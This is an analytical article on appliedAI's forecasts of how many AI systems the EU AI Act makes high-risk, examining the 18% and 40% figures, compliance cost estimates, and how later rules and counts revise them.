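# appliedAI's forecasts of how many AI systems the EU AI Act would make high-risk

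## The high-risk class and the Commission's estimate of its size

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems, which companies may put on the EU market only if the systems meet strict requirements. How much the law costs European business therefore depends a good deal on how many systems count as high-risk. The European Commission, which drafted the law in April 2021, assumed that 5% to 15% of AI systems would. The appliedAI Initiative, a Munich company that helps other firms adopt AI, published higher estimates during the negotiations.

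appliedAI published its startup survey, the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), on 12 December 2022. It ran the survey with Hub France IA and five other national AI organisations. 113 startups and 15 venture capital firms responded, and the startups chose the risk class of their own main product. In February 2023 appliedAI's non-profit subsidiary, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, published risk classes for 106 business AI systems online as the first batch of its *Risk Classification Database* (2024). appliedAI's classification study, *AI Act* (2023), analysed those systems in March 2023. appliedAI's reviewers classed 18% of them as high-risk and left 40% unclear. The 18% comes from this study, not the survey, though writers often date it to December 2022.

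### How the draft sorted AI systems

The Commission's draft sorted AI into three classes. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring, and allowed high-risk systems under conditions. Everything else was low-risk and faced no mandatory requirements except some transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. Those duties applied whether a system was high-risk or low-risk.

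Some versions of the scheme instead give transparency its own level. Gross (2021), in *Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, a Commission slide deck for national delegations, placed it between high and minimal risk. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's 2026 startup count, also has a separate tier for it. This choice affects how many systems count as low-risk but should not change the high-risk share.

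A system can enter the high-risk class by two routes. The first applies to products, such as medical devices and lifts, that existing EU law requires to pass a safety check by an outside body before sale. An AI system is high-risk if it is itself such a product or is a safety component of one. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The relevant laws are listed in an annex, here called the product-safety annex (Annex II in the draft, Annex I in the adopted Act). One company in the startup survey was building software that monitors intensive-care patients' heart rate, blood pressure and other signals and warns staff when pressure in a patient's brain is about to rise. The company expected the software to count as a medical device that needs outside certification, which would put it in the high-risk class.

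The other route is Annex III, which lists sensitive areas of use such as employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Classification under this route depends on a system's intended use. Software that sorts job applications is the standard example. Under the 2021 draft, every system intended for a listed use was high-risk, but negotiators later added an exemption.

In the impact assessment that accompanied the draft, the Commission explained how it had drawn up that list. Officials started from a catalogue of 132 AI use cases compiled for an international standard, added cases from other sources, and screened them all against criteria such as the severity of the harm, the number of people exposed, and whether the outcome could be reversed. They also considered having the law set general criteria and letting each provider assess its own risk, but rejected this because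 companies would face too much legal uncertainty and expense in working out whether the rules applied to them. appliedAI later reported finding the same kind of uncertainty under the fixed list.

### What the class costs a provider

The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it at work (the draft called deployers "users"). A firm that builds recruitment software is a provider, and an employer that screens applicants with it is a deployer. Deployers have to supervise the system and monitor how it runs. The Commission's impact assessment estimated that this would cost €5,000 to €8,000 a year in staff time. Providers have most of the other duties.

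The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks from development through use, control the quality of the data, write technical documentation and make sure the system keeps logs. Users need instructions that state the system's limits, and a human must be able to oversee and stop the system. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure. The provider also needs a quality management system, meaning documented internal procedures for developing, checking and correcting its products.

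A high-risk system then undergoes a conformity assessment, a check that it meets all these requirements. An outside body assesses AI in regulated products as part of the check those products already need, while providers assess most Annex III systems themselves.

Estimates of compliance costs differ by a factor of more than ten. The Commission estimated €6,000 to €7,000 for a system that costs €170,000 to develop, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for conformity assessment. The larger estimates come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Commission had ordered from outside consultants. The study estimated the costs for a company that has to build a quality management system and then bring one AI product to market.

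| Size of firm | Quality management system in place? | What the figure covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 employees | No | One-off costs only | €193,000–330,050 |
| 100 employees | No | One-off costs and first year of upkeep | €264,400–401,450 |
| 50 employees | No | One-off costs and first year of upkeep | €216,000–319,000 |
| 50 employees | Yes | One-off costs and first year of upkeep | €159,000–202,000 |

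People often quote the range in the top row for a firm of the wrong size. The startup survey's questionnaire gave €193,000 to €330,050 as the cost for an enterprise with 50 employees, but Renda and colleagues calculated that range for 100 employees, excluding upkeep. The correct range for an enterprise with 50 employees and no quality management system is €216,000 to €319,000, which is of the same order of magnitude.

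The evidence for all four rows is thin. Renda and colleagues took the line items from two interviews with one expert on health software at Philips, who described a company of 100 people launching one medical device. They showed the numbers to a workshop, where six of eleven respondents called them the most realistic estimates. Renda and colleagues adjusted the figures from 100 employees to 50 by assuming that, for most set-up and audit costs, half is fixed and half shrinks with headcount.

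The estimate is modeled on a medical-device firm, so it also includes outside auditors. In the study's line items, external audits and reviews account for roughly €60,000 to €88,000 of the total for a 50-person firm without a quality management system. A provider of recruitment software that assesses itself could avoid much of that cost. The figure for firms that already have such a system also looks high, because it includes €62,400 for a full-time employee to maintain the system, although Renda and colleagues write that such firms bear this cost anyway.

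The Commission's estimate of a few thousand euros differs from these six-figure sums mostly because of a disagreement about who already has a quality management system. The disagreement became public within months. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, counted the cost of setting up such a system, while Commission staff said that most companies making AI systems already had one and that including that cost would be "misleading". The Commission's argument is reasonable for makers of medical devices, since EU law already requires them to have such a system. It is much weaker for young software companies that have never sold a regulated product, which are the companies appliedAI surveyed.

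### Where the 5% to 15% came from

The Commission used the range in its impact assessment to calculate the cost of compliance. It took a high estimate of EU investment in AI in 2025, €65 billion, and assumed that compliance would add 4% to 5% to the cost of a system. The total would be about €3 billion if the law covered all AI. Since the heavy duties would apply only to high-risk systems, the Commission then needed to estimate their share of all AI.

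The Commission conceded in its impact assessment that it could not give a precise estimate of the size of the high-risk class, because the legislator had not yet settled the list of high-risk applications. It reasoned that since the class rests on "exceptional circumstances", "no more than 5% to 15%" of applications should fall into it. It gave no other argument for this range and did not use the 132 use cases its officials had from drawing up the list. It then multiplied €3 billion by the range and rounded generously to get a total of €100 million to €500 million. The next page states the range more firmly, as the share of applications that "are estimated to constitute a high risk".

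The consultants' study gives no firmer basis for an estimate. Renda and colleagues assumed a flat 10% and added that the "actual proportion is unknown" and would depend on the legal definition. They also noted that the share would change as companies responded to the rules, and some of their interviewees said they might avoid building regulated systems.

The 5% to 15% was a guess about applications, which the Commission used as a share of spending. It is not an estimate of the proportion of firms with a high-risk product, which can be much higher. Suppose that one application in ten is high-risk and that a company sells four. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one is high-risk is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. About a third of such companies would then have a high-risk product, even if the Commission's assumption were exactly right. The classification study counted systems, as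 the Commission did. The startup survey and the 2026 startup count counted companies, the survey by each firm's main product and the 2026 count by its riskiest one.

The Commission's 15% was an estimate rather than a finding, so a higher count would mainly change the cost projection. On the Commission's own formula, an 18% share means a cost of about €540 million instead of at most €500 million, a modest increase. If every unclear case in appliedAI's sample also turned out to be high-risk, the share would be 58% and the cost about €1.7 billion. Both figures assume that the 106 business systems in the sample are typical of all AI in Europe, but appliedAI said they were not.

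### appliedAI and its interest in the result

appliedAI started in 2017 with the aim of speeding up the use of AI in European industry, and by March 2023 it had more than 80 employees. It works with partner companies and offers services and training programmes to firms that want to adopt AI. Several of those partners sat in the working group that turned the draft's classification rules into the method behind the classification study. The non-profit appliedAI Institute for Europe, which runs the database and produced the 2026 startup count, is a subsidiary of the company and has support from a foundation, KI-Stiftung Heilbronn. Andreas Liebl managed both organisations at the time of the survey and is an author of both the survey and the classification study.

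The Bavarian State Ministry for Digital Affairs was also involved in the classification study. The publisher's page lists it beside appliedAI, and the minister, Judith Gerlach, wrote a foreword in which she called some of the results "alarming". The Bavarian State Government's press release, *Studie zu KI-Regulierung* (2023), describes a joint study meant to show negotiators in Brussels how the rules would affect companies. It opens by saying that well over half of companies' AI applications could be high-risk, which is the upper bound if every unclear case is counted, and gives the 18% only later. It also puts the possible extra cost at well over €350,000, more than Renda and colleagues had calculated for a 50-person firm. The ministry was already running a programme with appliedAI to bring AI into smaller Bavarian companies, and it later funded the project that produced the 2026 count.

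appliedAI had a clear interest in what these numbers showed. A wide high-risk class makes its partners and customers more hesitant about AI, and the startup survey had already asked lawmakers to narrow the criteria until the share came closer to 5% to 15%. The company was also developing a risk-classification tool and other aids to compliance, and confusing rules create demand for those. A result with many high-risk and many unclear cases suited it better than one that agreed with the Commission.

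This is a reason to examine how the reviewers handled doubtful cases, but it gives little reason to doubt the 18%, which is just above the Commission's range. appliedAI also wrote, against its own interest, that after discussions with European institutions most of the unclear cases could turn out to be low-risk. Anyone can check the classifications because the database is free and open.

### Timetable

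appliedAI worked from drafts, the latest of them the Council's text of November 2022, and the law has changed twice since: once when the EU adopted it, and again through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that the Commission proposed in November 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the day it took effect. Lawmakers explained the delay in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment itself: the technical standards were late, and so were the national arrangements for conformity assessment. The new deadlines appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, an online copy of the Act's classification rules. As of December 2026, no provider yet has to meet the high-risk requirements.

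| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission publishes its draft and the 5% to 15% assumption |
| November 2022 | The Council produces the draft text that the classification study uses |
| 12 December 2022 | appliedAI publishes the startup survey |
| February 2023 | The online database opens with 106 systems |
| March 2023 | appliedAI publishes the classification study |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
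| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for Annex III systems (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for systems under the product-safety annex (previously 2 August 2027) |

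## How appliedAI sorted 106 business AI systems

The 106 systems in the classification study came from a library that appliedAI had built earlier with money from Germany's economics ministry. The library was meant to give companies examples of what AI can do, and appliedAI did not have the AI Act in mind when compiling it. Each entry describes a company's situation, the problem it wanted to solve, what the AI system does and who uses it. appliedAI writes that it picked the examples at random from public sources and that they are purely illustrative. The systems cover ten business functions, with 8 to 14 in each.

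### The four questions

For each system, the reviewers asked whether it was AI as the Act defines it, whether it fell within the Act's scope, whether the Act prohibited it, and whether it was high-risk. To answer the last question, they checked both the product-safety annex and Annex III. They noted which provisions applied and, where they could not decide, why. They excluded no system at the first two questions, although several belonged to American organisations, so they evidently treated every system as if it were on sale in the EU. A later version of the method, on the appliedAI Institute's *European AI Regulation (AI Act)* web page, adds a question about whether the system interacts with people.

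The reviewers had to rule out every entry in both annexes before calling a system low-risk, so a single entry that might apply was enough to classify the system as unclear. Cautious reviewers following this rule will report many unclear cases even if the law is fairly well drafted.

appliedAI states that it applied the Commission's draft of April 2021 and noted where later drafts differed. In practice it mixed them. The Annex III passages that it prints under the label "April 2021" mostly have the wording of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the text that the member states' governments had negotiated by November 2022. Two of the Council's changes matter here. The April 2021 draft covered AI that law enforcement authorities use, and the Council added AI that others use "on their behalf". The Council also added critical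 digital infrastructure. But appliedAI's list still includes two police uses that the Council had deleted, deepfake detection and crime analytics, so it matches neither draft.

### The counts

| Business function | High-risk | Unclear | Low-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting and finance | 3 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Purchasing | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Research and development | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| IT and security | 2 | 6 | 2 | 11 (one possibly prohibited) |
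| Customer service | 4 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Logistics and supply chain | 0 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Marketing and sales | 0 | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| Human resources | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Production | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Legal | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| **All** | **19** | **42** | **44** | **106** |

The possibly prohibited system screens people at Oakland airport in California, partly using facial recognition. The reviewers didn't have enough information to tell whether an exception to the ban would cover it.

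Nearly half of the high-risk systems were in human resources, because Annex III explicitly lists recruitment and the evaluation of staff. The annexes hardly mention marketing, and 13 of the 14 marketing systems were low-risk. The reviewers could not classify any system in accounting and finance as low-risk.

The low end of appliedAI's range, 18%, is the 19 high-risk systems out of 106. The high end, 58%, adds the 42 unclear cases, for a total of 61. Leaving out the unclear cases gives 19 of 64, or 30%, a figure appliedAI did not publish. The appliedAI Institute calculated its 2026 startup count this way, so 30% is the better figure to compare with that count, although the startup count covers companies rather than systems. But 30% is a weak estimate of the true share because it assumes that the unclear cases would split as the clear ones did. They probably would not, since only one of them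 came from human resources.

### Why 42 systems stayed unclear

In 12 of the unclear cases, the doubt was about the product-safety annex, and in the other 30 it was about Annex III. The Annex III cases concerned law enforcement (13), employment (5), critical infrastructure (5), the justice system (3), education (2) and essential services such as credit (2).

The strangest employment case is a recipe chatbot from Maggi, which makes spices and instant soups. The bot suggests dishes based on customers' tastes and the ingredients they have at home, and explains things like how to peel a pineapple. Annex III covers AI meant "to allocate tasks based on individual behavior or personal traits". The reviewers thought cooking instructions might be tasks, so they could not clearly rule out the high-risk class. But the passage is about people in work-related contractual relationships, and Maggi's customers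 have no such relationship with the company. appliedAI counted the chatbot as unclear, although it later concedes in the same study that a cooking chatbot someone uses privately is probably not high-risk, because nothing bad happens to a person who ignores the recipe.

Other employment cases are much harder to classify. Swisscom, a Swiss telecoms company, uses AI to route each incoming call to the agent likely to handle it best. That looks like allocating tasks to workers according to their personal characteristics, so a provider would have good reason to worry that the system is high-risk.

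The law enforcement cases, the largest group of unclear ones, were unclear mostly because of the words "on behalf of". One example is anti-fraud software that checks payments as they happen and holds suspicious ones for a human to review. Banks are legally required to look for money laundering, and the study's reviewers could not tell whether a bank that does so is acting on behalf of the police. They had the same doubt about a program that checks employees' expense claims at Electrolux, since a false claim can be a crime. In all five unclear law enforcement cases that the study describes in detail, the user is a private company or a non-profit. All five would probably have been low-risk under the April 2021 draft, which appliedAI said it was applying, because that draft did not include "on behalf of" and covered only the authorities themselves.

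For the product-safety annex, the difficulty was usually the term "safety component". In one case, cameras beside a railway line photograph passing freight trains, and software sorts any damage into seven types and reports it to the maintenance team. If the software misses a cracked part, people could get hurt. But the cameras are not part of the train or the track, so it is unclear whether they are a component of anything. The same question comes up with most predictive maintenance software. Here the answer has little effect on costs, because the draft did not apply the high-risk requirements directly to systems under the part of the annex that lists EU laws on rail, cars, ships and aircraft. appliedAI points this out, but the case still counts towards the 58%.

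The critical infrastructure example is security software that searches a company's network for weaknesses a hacker could exploit. The customer in the study is Aprio, a business adviser, but the same software could protect a power company, so its risk class would depend on who buys it. The reviewers did not know whether a provider could stay low-risk by refusing to sell to critical operators. The Council's draft stated that components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components, which would make the software low-risk. The reviewers noted this but left the case as unclear.

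At least one unclear case probably belongs in the high-risk class. Amazon installed cameras in its delivery vans that watch drivers for behaviour such as yawning, speeding or hard braking, and upload footage of unsafe driving for the company to review. The reviewers asked only whether the cameras were a safety component in road traffic. They did not consider the employment heading, which closely fits these cameras because it covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour.

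### A forecast about law and a forecast about behaviour

appliedAI worked out what would follow if all 42 unclear cases fell on one side or the other. In its low-risk scenario they all turn out to be low-risk and the share stays at 18%. It attributes this reading to the European institutions that were drafting the law. In the high-risk scenario all 42 count as high-risk. appliedAI bases this one on feedback from companies and on its assumption that managers avoid risk.

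The officials are predicting how regulators and courts will read the text, while the companies are predicting what firms will do while they are unsure. Both can be right, because a bank might drop an anti-fraud project for fear of the high-risk duties and a court might decide years later that the duties never applied. So the 58% is a poor estimate of how many systems the law makes high-risk, though it may be a fair guess at how many projects the law makes people nervous about.

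Officials expected most of the 42 unclear cases to be low-risk, but the scenario treats all of them as low-risk. If "most" means at least 22, up to 20 could be high-risk, and the high-risk share could reach 39 of 106, or 37%. appliedAI does not name the officials or say how many of the cases they looked at.

There is also little evidence of how companies would respond to the uncertainty. appliedAI had heard from vendors that customers were very reluctant to use AI that might be high-risk. It also cites a survey by Bitkom, the German digital industry association, in which 49% of companies named legal uncertainty as a barrier to using AI. These reports suggest that companies were worried, but they don't show how many would give up a project because of it and how many would pay a lawyer to settle the question instead.

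appliedAI then compared each function's high-risk share with companies' interest in using AI there, and drew a line at 50%, above which it expected the rules to deter investment. In the high-risk scenario only marketing and purchasing stay below the line and still attract strong interest. This looks like a dramatic change, but it depends on very few systems. Research and development, production, logistics and customer service end up between 55% and 57%, and one high-risk system fewer in each would bring it to 50% or below. appliedAI acknowledges that the 50% line is hypothetical.

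### How the design could shift the 18% and the 40%

The 18% depends heavily on the mix of business functions in the sample. The library contains about the same number of systems for each function, whether or not companies use AI equally in all of them. Outside human resources, only 10 of 96 systems (about 10%) were high-risk. If human resources made up 5% of business AI instead of the sample's 9%, the overall share would be about 14%, and if it made up 20%, the share would be about 26%. Nobody knows the real proportion. Even a random sample of 106 systems would have a margin of error running from roughly 12% to 26%. The 18% exceeds the top of the Commission's assumed range by about three systems, which is too few to show that the Commission was wrong.

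appliedAI left out AI for particular industries and sectors, among them medicine, aviation, cars, education and public administration. Many of these are areas that the two annexes were written to cover, so the 18% is probably too low as an estimate for all AI. The effect on the 40% is harder to guess. A company that makes medical devices usually knows whether its product needs outside certification, which would reduce the number of unclear cases, but more products would also mean more arguments about safety components.

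Some of the systems were in use outside Europe, which doesn't obviously bias the results in either direction. They included the study's only possibly prohibited system and one unclear case, in which an American civil-rights group searched documents for a lawsuit against a private parole company.

The short descriptions almost certainly raised the share of unclear cases, which was 40%. Many entries read like customer success stories and omit facts a lawyer would ask for. appliedAI accepts that missing detail caused some of the unclear cases and that more information might reduce their share. Fuller descriptions could raise or lower the 18% classed as high-risk, since they can show that a system is high-risk as easily as they can show that it isn't.

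But more detail would not have removed all the doubt. In *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), 78 employees of a large industrial company used an online tool to classify AI systems under the adopted Act. People whose system had a clearly defined purpose answered with more confidence, which fits appliedAI's explanation. But in the 11 sessions the researchers observed, participants brought their own projects and still found "safety component" one of the hardest terms. Of the 67 people who used the tool alone, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), by a team at the University of Kaiserslautern, also found it often unclear whether some provisions applied to a given case.

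The printed examples also suggest that the reviewers did not always apply the same standard. They classed Danske Bank's anti-money-laundering software as high-risk because it looks for crimes. They classed the very similar anti-fraud software as unclear because it might not be used on behalf of the police, although the same doubt applies to Danske Bank's software. The appliedAI Institute for Europe mentions several rounds of review, some with outside experts, but neither it nor appliedAI has published any measure of how often reviewers agreed.

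appliedAI describes five of the 19 high-risk systems in detail, and Danske Bank's is one of four that look shaky. The second is software that protects the Energy Saving Trust from cyberattacks, which is high-risk only on the assumption that this energy-efficiency organisation helps to generate or distribute electricity. Under the Council's draft it would not have been high-risk at all. The third warns a lender when companies are heading for insolvency, and is high-risk only if it also assesses individuals. The fourth entry seems to have merged two different products, voice recognition for a bank's telephone line and the search function of a shopping platform. Only the fifth, which analyses video interviews with job applicants, is straightforward. Without the four doubtful ones the high-risk share would be 15 of 106, or 14%, inside the Commission's range. The human resources systems are probably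 much safer, and cases like Amazon's cameras would push the share back up.

The summary of the study's German edition also gives slightly different figures, with 19% high-risk, 41% low-risk and 39% unclear (appliedAI, 2023). The difference is about one system per class, which is trivial for the headline result but fits the impression that some of these decisions were close. If a second team classified the same 106 systems without seeing the first team's answers, the comparison would show how much of the 40% rated unclear comes from the law and how much from the reviewers.

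## The 18% and 40% under the adopted Act and in later counts

The adopted Act and the Commission's draft guidance on it settle many of the cases that appliedAI's reviewers found hard, mostly as low-risk. Under them, four of the five systems that the study describes in detail as high-risk probably no longer count as high-risk. Two later counts found far fewer unclear cases than appliedAI did and a somewhat larger share of high-risk systems.

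### The Article 6(3) exemption

The biggest change to the classification rules is Article 6(3), which lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk class even though Annex III lists its use. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
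- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify for the exemption. Before selling a system, they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The exemption does not apply to systems that are high-risk under the product-safety annex.

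A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means any automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, behaviour or performance at work. Most software for recruiting and evaluating staff therefore cannot use the exemption, and 9 of appliedAI's 19 high-risk systems were in human resources.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, narrow the exemption further. A provider can't qualify just by adding a human reviewer. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for could be exempt, but software that ranks documents or labels them "useful" and "less useful" could not. If a provider splits a system into modules that together influence a decision about someone, the modules count as one system.

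These guidelines missed their deadline of 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

One passage in the draft guidelines could make the high-risk class larger. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose and class it as high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. When appliedAI's reviewers considered Aprio's security software, they asked whether a provider could stay low-risk by ruling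 out certain customers. Under the draft guidelines it could, if it did so clearly in all its materials.

### Eight of the study's cases under the new rules

appliedAI describes only some of its 106 systems in detail, so retesting them can't produce a new overall share. The table shows where eight of them would probably fall now.

| System | Class in 2023 | Probable class now | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
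| Voice recognition for a bank's telephone line | High-risk | Low-risk | Annex III |
| Danske Bank's money-laundering detection | High-risk | Low-risk | Draft guidelines |
| Cyberattack detection at the Energy Saving Trust | High-risk | Low-risk | Preamble to the Act |
| Insolvency warnings for a lender | High-risk | Low-risk if it assesses only companies | Draft guidelines |
| Video interview analysis | High-risk | High-risk | Annex III |
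| Anti-fraud checks on payments | Unclear | Low-risk | Draft guidelines |
| Swisscom's call routing | Unclear | High-risk | Annex III |
| Cameras that inspect freight trains | Unclear | Unclear | None |

The bank's voice system changes classification because the adopted Annex III excludes biometric verification, which only confirms that people are who they claim to be. The reviewers had treated the system as biometric identification, which picks an unknown person out of many.

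The money-laundering and anti-fraud cases depended on the meaning of "on behalf of" law enforcement. The European Commission now explains that a private company acts on behalf of an authority only if the authority has delegated work to it or asked for its help in specific cases. A company that looks for money laundering to meet a legal obligation acts on its own behalf, and the draft guidelines give the example of an accounting firm doing this. The Act also exempts systems that detect financial fraud from its rule on credit scoring.

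The same reasoning settles all five unclear law enforcement cases that the study describes, at least under the law enforcement heading. But one of them, Electrolux's software for checking individual employees' expense claims, may be high-risk because Annex III also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour. It is debatable whether checking receipts counts as that.

The Act's preamble keeps the Council's sentence that components used only for cybersecurity are not safety components. Under that sentence, the Energy Saving Trust's software is not a safety component, and neither are two similar systems whose risk class the reviewers left unclear. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* points out that a system outside the critical infrastructure heading can still be high-risk through the product-safety annex. That leaves some doubt about another of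 appliedAI's cases, a tool that manages a drug company's connected devices, which might include insulin pumps.

For the insolvency software, the reviewers worried that some of the lender's debtors might be individuals. The draft guidelines do not treat credit scoring of companies as high-risk, even when the owner personally backs the loan. They are less clear about sole traders. The European Commission says that sole traders count as natural persons, but then gives an example in which scoring the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person if the system uses only business data.

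Video interview analysis is still high-risk, and because it profiles applicants it can't use the exemption. The Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons, so a closely related product might now be illegal. The software in appliedAI's example profiles personality and communication style, which is probably different enough to stay legal. Amazon's van cameras detect yawning, but the Act's preamble states that fatigue is not an emotion. The cameras are probably still high-risk, because they monitor how drivers behave. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the employment rules also cover freelancers and platform workers, so Amazon could not avoid them by using self-employed drivers.

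Swisscom's routing is the clearest case of a system moving up. It sends calls to the agents who perform best on each type of call, so it allocates tasks by personal characteristics. It also has to evaluate each agent's performance, which is profiling. The study also covers Linde, a gas company whose software plans deliveries to pubs. That software also decides what workers do, but it relies on the pubs' orders, not the drivers' characteristics. The appliedAI Institute for Europe makes the same distinction for shift planning, which it considers potentially low-risk if it follows expected customer numbers and high-risk if it uses information about employees.

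The Article 6(3) exemption does not decide any of these eight cases. Narrower definitions and the Commission's explanations did the work.

### Doubts about safety components

The classification of the train cameras remains unclear because the adopted definition of a safety component is almost the same as in the 2021 draft. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* describes two ways a system can meet the definition under the Commission's draft guidelines: its purpose is to prevent harm, or its failure would endanger people or property. The second could include software that nobody designed with safety in mind. The cameras could easily qualify that way, but this doesn't settle whether they are a component of the train at all.

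The Commission takes a narrower view for critical infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald reports that tools that only inform, support or optimise fall outside the class if they do not protect anything directly. Some cases will still be arguable, such as another Linde system that predicts road hazards for the company's truck drivers. It only provides information, but does so to prevent accidents.

People who have to classify their own systems also struggle with the product-safety rules. At the industrial company Schnitzer and colleagues studied, nine of the employees who had difficulty with the classification tool mentioned the question about whether EU product law covers their system and requires an outside check. To answer it, they have to know the scope and procedures of about 20 laws. Ten people from the earlier, observed group answered a follow-up questionnaire, and only half agreed they felt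 confident using the tool without help.

Schnitzer and colleagues measured confidence and difficulty, not whether people reached the right answer, and collected their data before the Commission issued its draft guidelines. Still, the pattern differs from appliedAI's, where Annex III caused 30 of the 42 unclear cases. An industrial company naturally has more trouble with product law than a bank or a marketing department. Since the draft guidelines resolve several of appliedAI's Annex III problems, product law may well cause most of the remaining doubt.

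### What happened to appliedAI's requests

In the classification study, appliedAI asked lawmakers and authorities for a list of clarifications. They granted about half of it:

- **Critical infrastructure:** appliedAI wanted one European definition instead of national ones. The Act has one, taken from an EU directive.
- **"On behalf of":** appliedAI wanted an explanation of when a company acts for the police. The Commission gave one in the draft guidelines, three years later.
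- **Guidance with examples:** The Act required it, and the draft guidelines contain many examples.
- **Binding answers from a central European portal:** The Commission runs a service desk that takes questions, but its guidelines are not binding.
- **Safety component:** appliedAI wanted the definition to focus on cases where AI is the main or only safeguard. Lawmakers did not add this.
- **"Task", "evidence" and "criminal offence":** appliedAI wanted definitions of all three. The Act defines none of them.

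appliedAI can't take much credit for the changes. The Council had already written the European definition of critical infrastructure and the cybersecurity sentence into its text of November 2022, four months before the study came out. The startup survey had asked for narrower criteria, and the Article 6(3) exemption does narrow them, but many other groups were lobbying for the same thing.

appliedAI published the 40% figure partly to persuade lawmakers to make the draft Act clearer. If a reviewer today found the risk classification unclear for only 15% of the same systems, that would not show that the 2023 figure was wrong, because the reviewer would be applying the adopted Act instead of the draft.

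The Digital Omnibus probably matters less here. The appliedAI Institute for Europe said it changed the timetable but not the substance of the classification rules. The institute was commenting on the provisional deal of May 2026, not the text adopted in July.

### A second team's 535 systems

At about the same time as appliedAI, Hauer and colleagues at the University of Kaiserslautern used the April 2021 draft to classify AI products and projects from a public map of German AI. About 30% would have been regulated, and the rest were low-risk. They warned that their list was not representative.

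In September 2024 the appliedAI Institute for Europe added 535 of these systems to its online database, which already held appliedAI's 106. Of the combined 641, almost 3 in 10 are high-risk and about 1 in 10 are unclear. The Institute's summary gives these shares only for the whole database, but subtracting appliedAI's systems gives rough figures for the second team. About 64 of the 641 systems are unclear, and 42 of those are appliedAI's, which leaves about 22 of the other 535, or 4%. Allowing for rounding in "about 1 in 10", the second team's unclear share was probably between 2% and 7%. The same subtraction puts its high-risk share at around 30%.

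appliedAI found 40% of systems unclear, while the Kaiserslautern team found about 4% under a similar version of the law. Part of the gap comes from the phrase "on behalf of", which made most of appliedAI's 13 law enforcement cases unclear. The phrase was not in the law enforcement entries of the April 2021 draft, which the Kaiserslautern team used. But even without those 13 cases, appliedAI would still have had 29 unclear systems, or 27%.

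The samples also differed. The database links 147 systems to the product-safety annex. At most 31 of them can be from appliedAI's batch (its 19 high-risk systems plus the 12 that were unclear for this reason), so at least 116 must have come from the Kaiserslautern team. The Institute notes that the database contains many medical devices, and these are often easy to classify. They also help explain why the Kaiserslautern team's high-risk share was so much higher than 18%.

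The rest of the gap probably comes from how the teams handled doubt. Hauer and colleagues also reported that it was often unclear whether a provision applied, yet they left very few systems unclassified, so they must usually have chosen the more likely class. appliedAI's reviewers labelled such systems unclear. The 40% is a fair count of systems whose classification a cautious reader could question, but a poor estimate of how many a reasonable lawyer would be unable to classify.

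### The 2026 startup count

The appliedAI Institute for Europe then counted startups by risk class under the adopted Act, using its own directory of German AI startups. Companies join the directory by applying or being nominated by partners such as venture capital firms. A language model with web search read the startups' websites and described 2,451 use cases at 628 companies. Five other language models classified each use case by majority vote, with ties going to the lower risk class. Two people then checked the results and discussed any disagreements. Each startup received the class of its riskiest use case.

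The reviewers could not classify 69 startups. Of the remaining 559, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk, 147 (26.3%) had only transparency duties and 270 (48.3%) were low-risk. None had a prohibited product. Of all 628 startups, 22.6% were high-risk and 11% were unclassified, so the high-risk share lies between 23% and 34%.

| Count | What it covers | Law applied | High-risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
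| appliedAI, 2023 | 106 business systems | Mixture of drafts | 18% | 40% |
| Hauer and colleagues, 2023 | 535 German systems | April 2021 draft | about 30% | about 4% |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2026 | 628 German startups | Adopted Act without Article 6(3) | 22.6% | 11% |

The models alone put 197 of the 559 startups (35%) in the high-risk class. Human reviewers then moved 55 of these to a lower class and added none. The models may have missed no high-risk startups, but the reviewers saw each label before judging for themselves, and it is easier to reject a stated reason for calling something high-risk than to notice one that five models overlooked. The 89.6% accuracy the Institute reports for its tool only measures how often the reviewers agreed with it.

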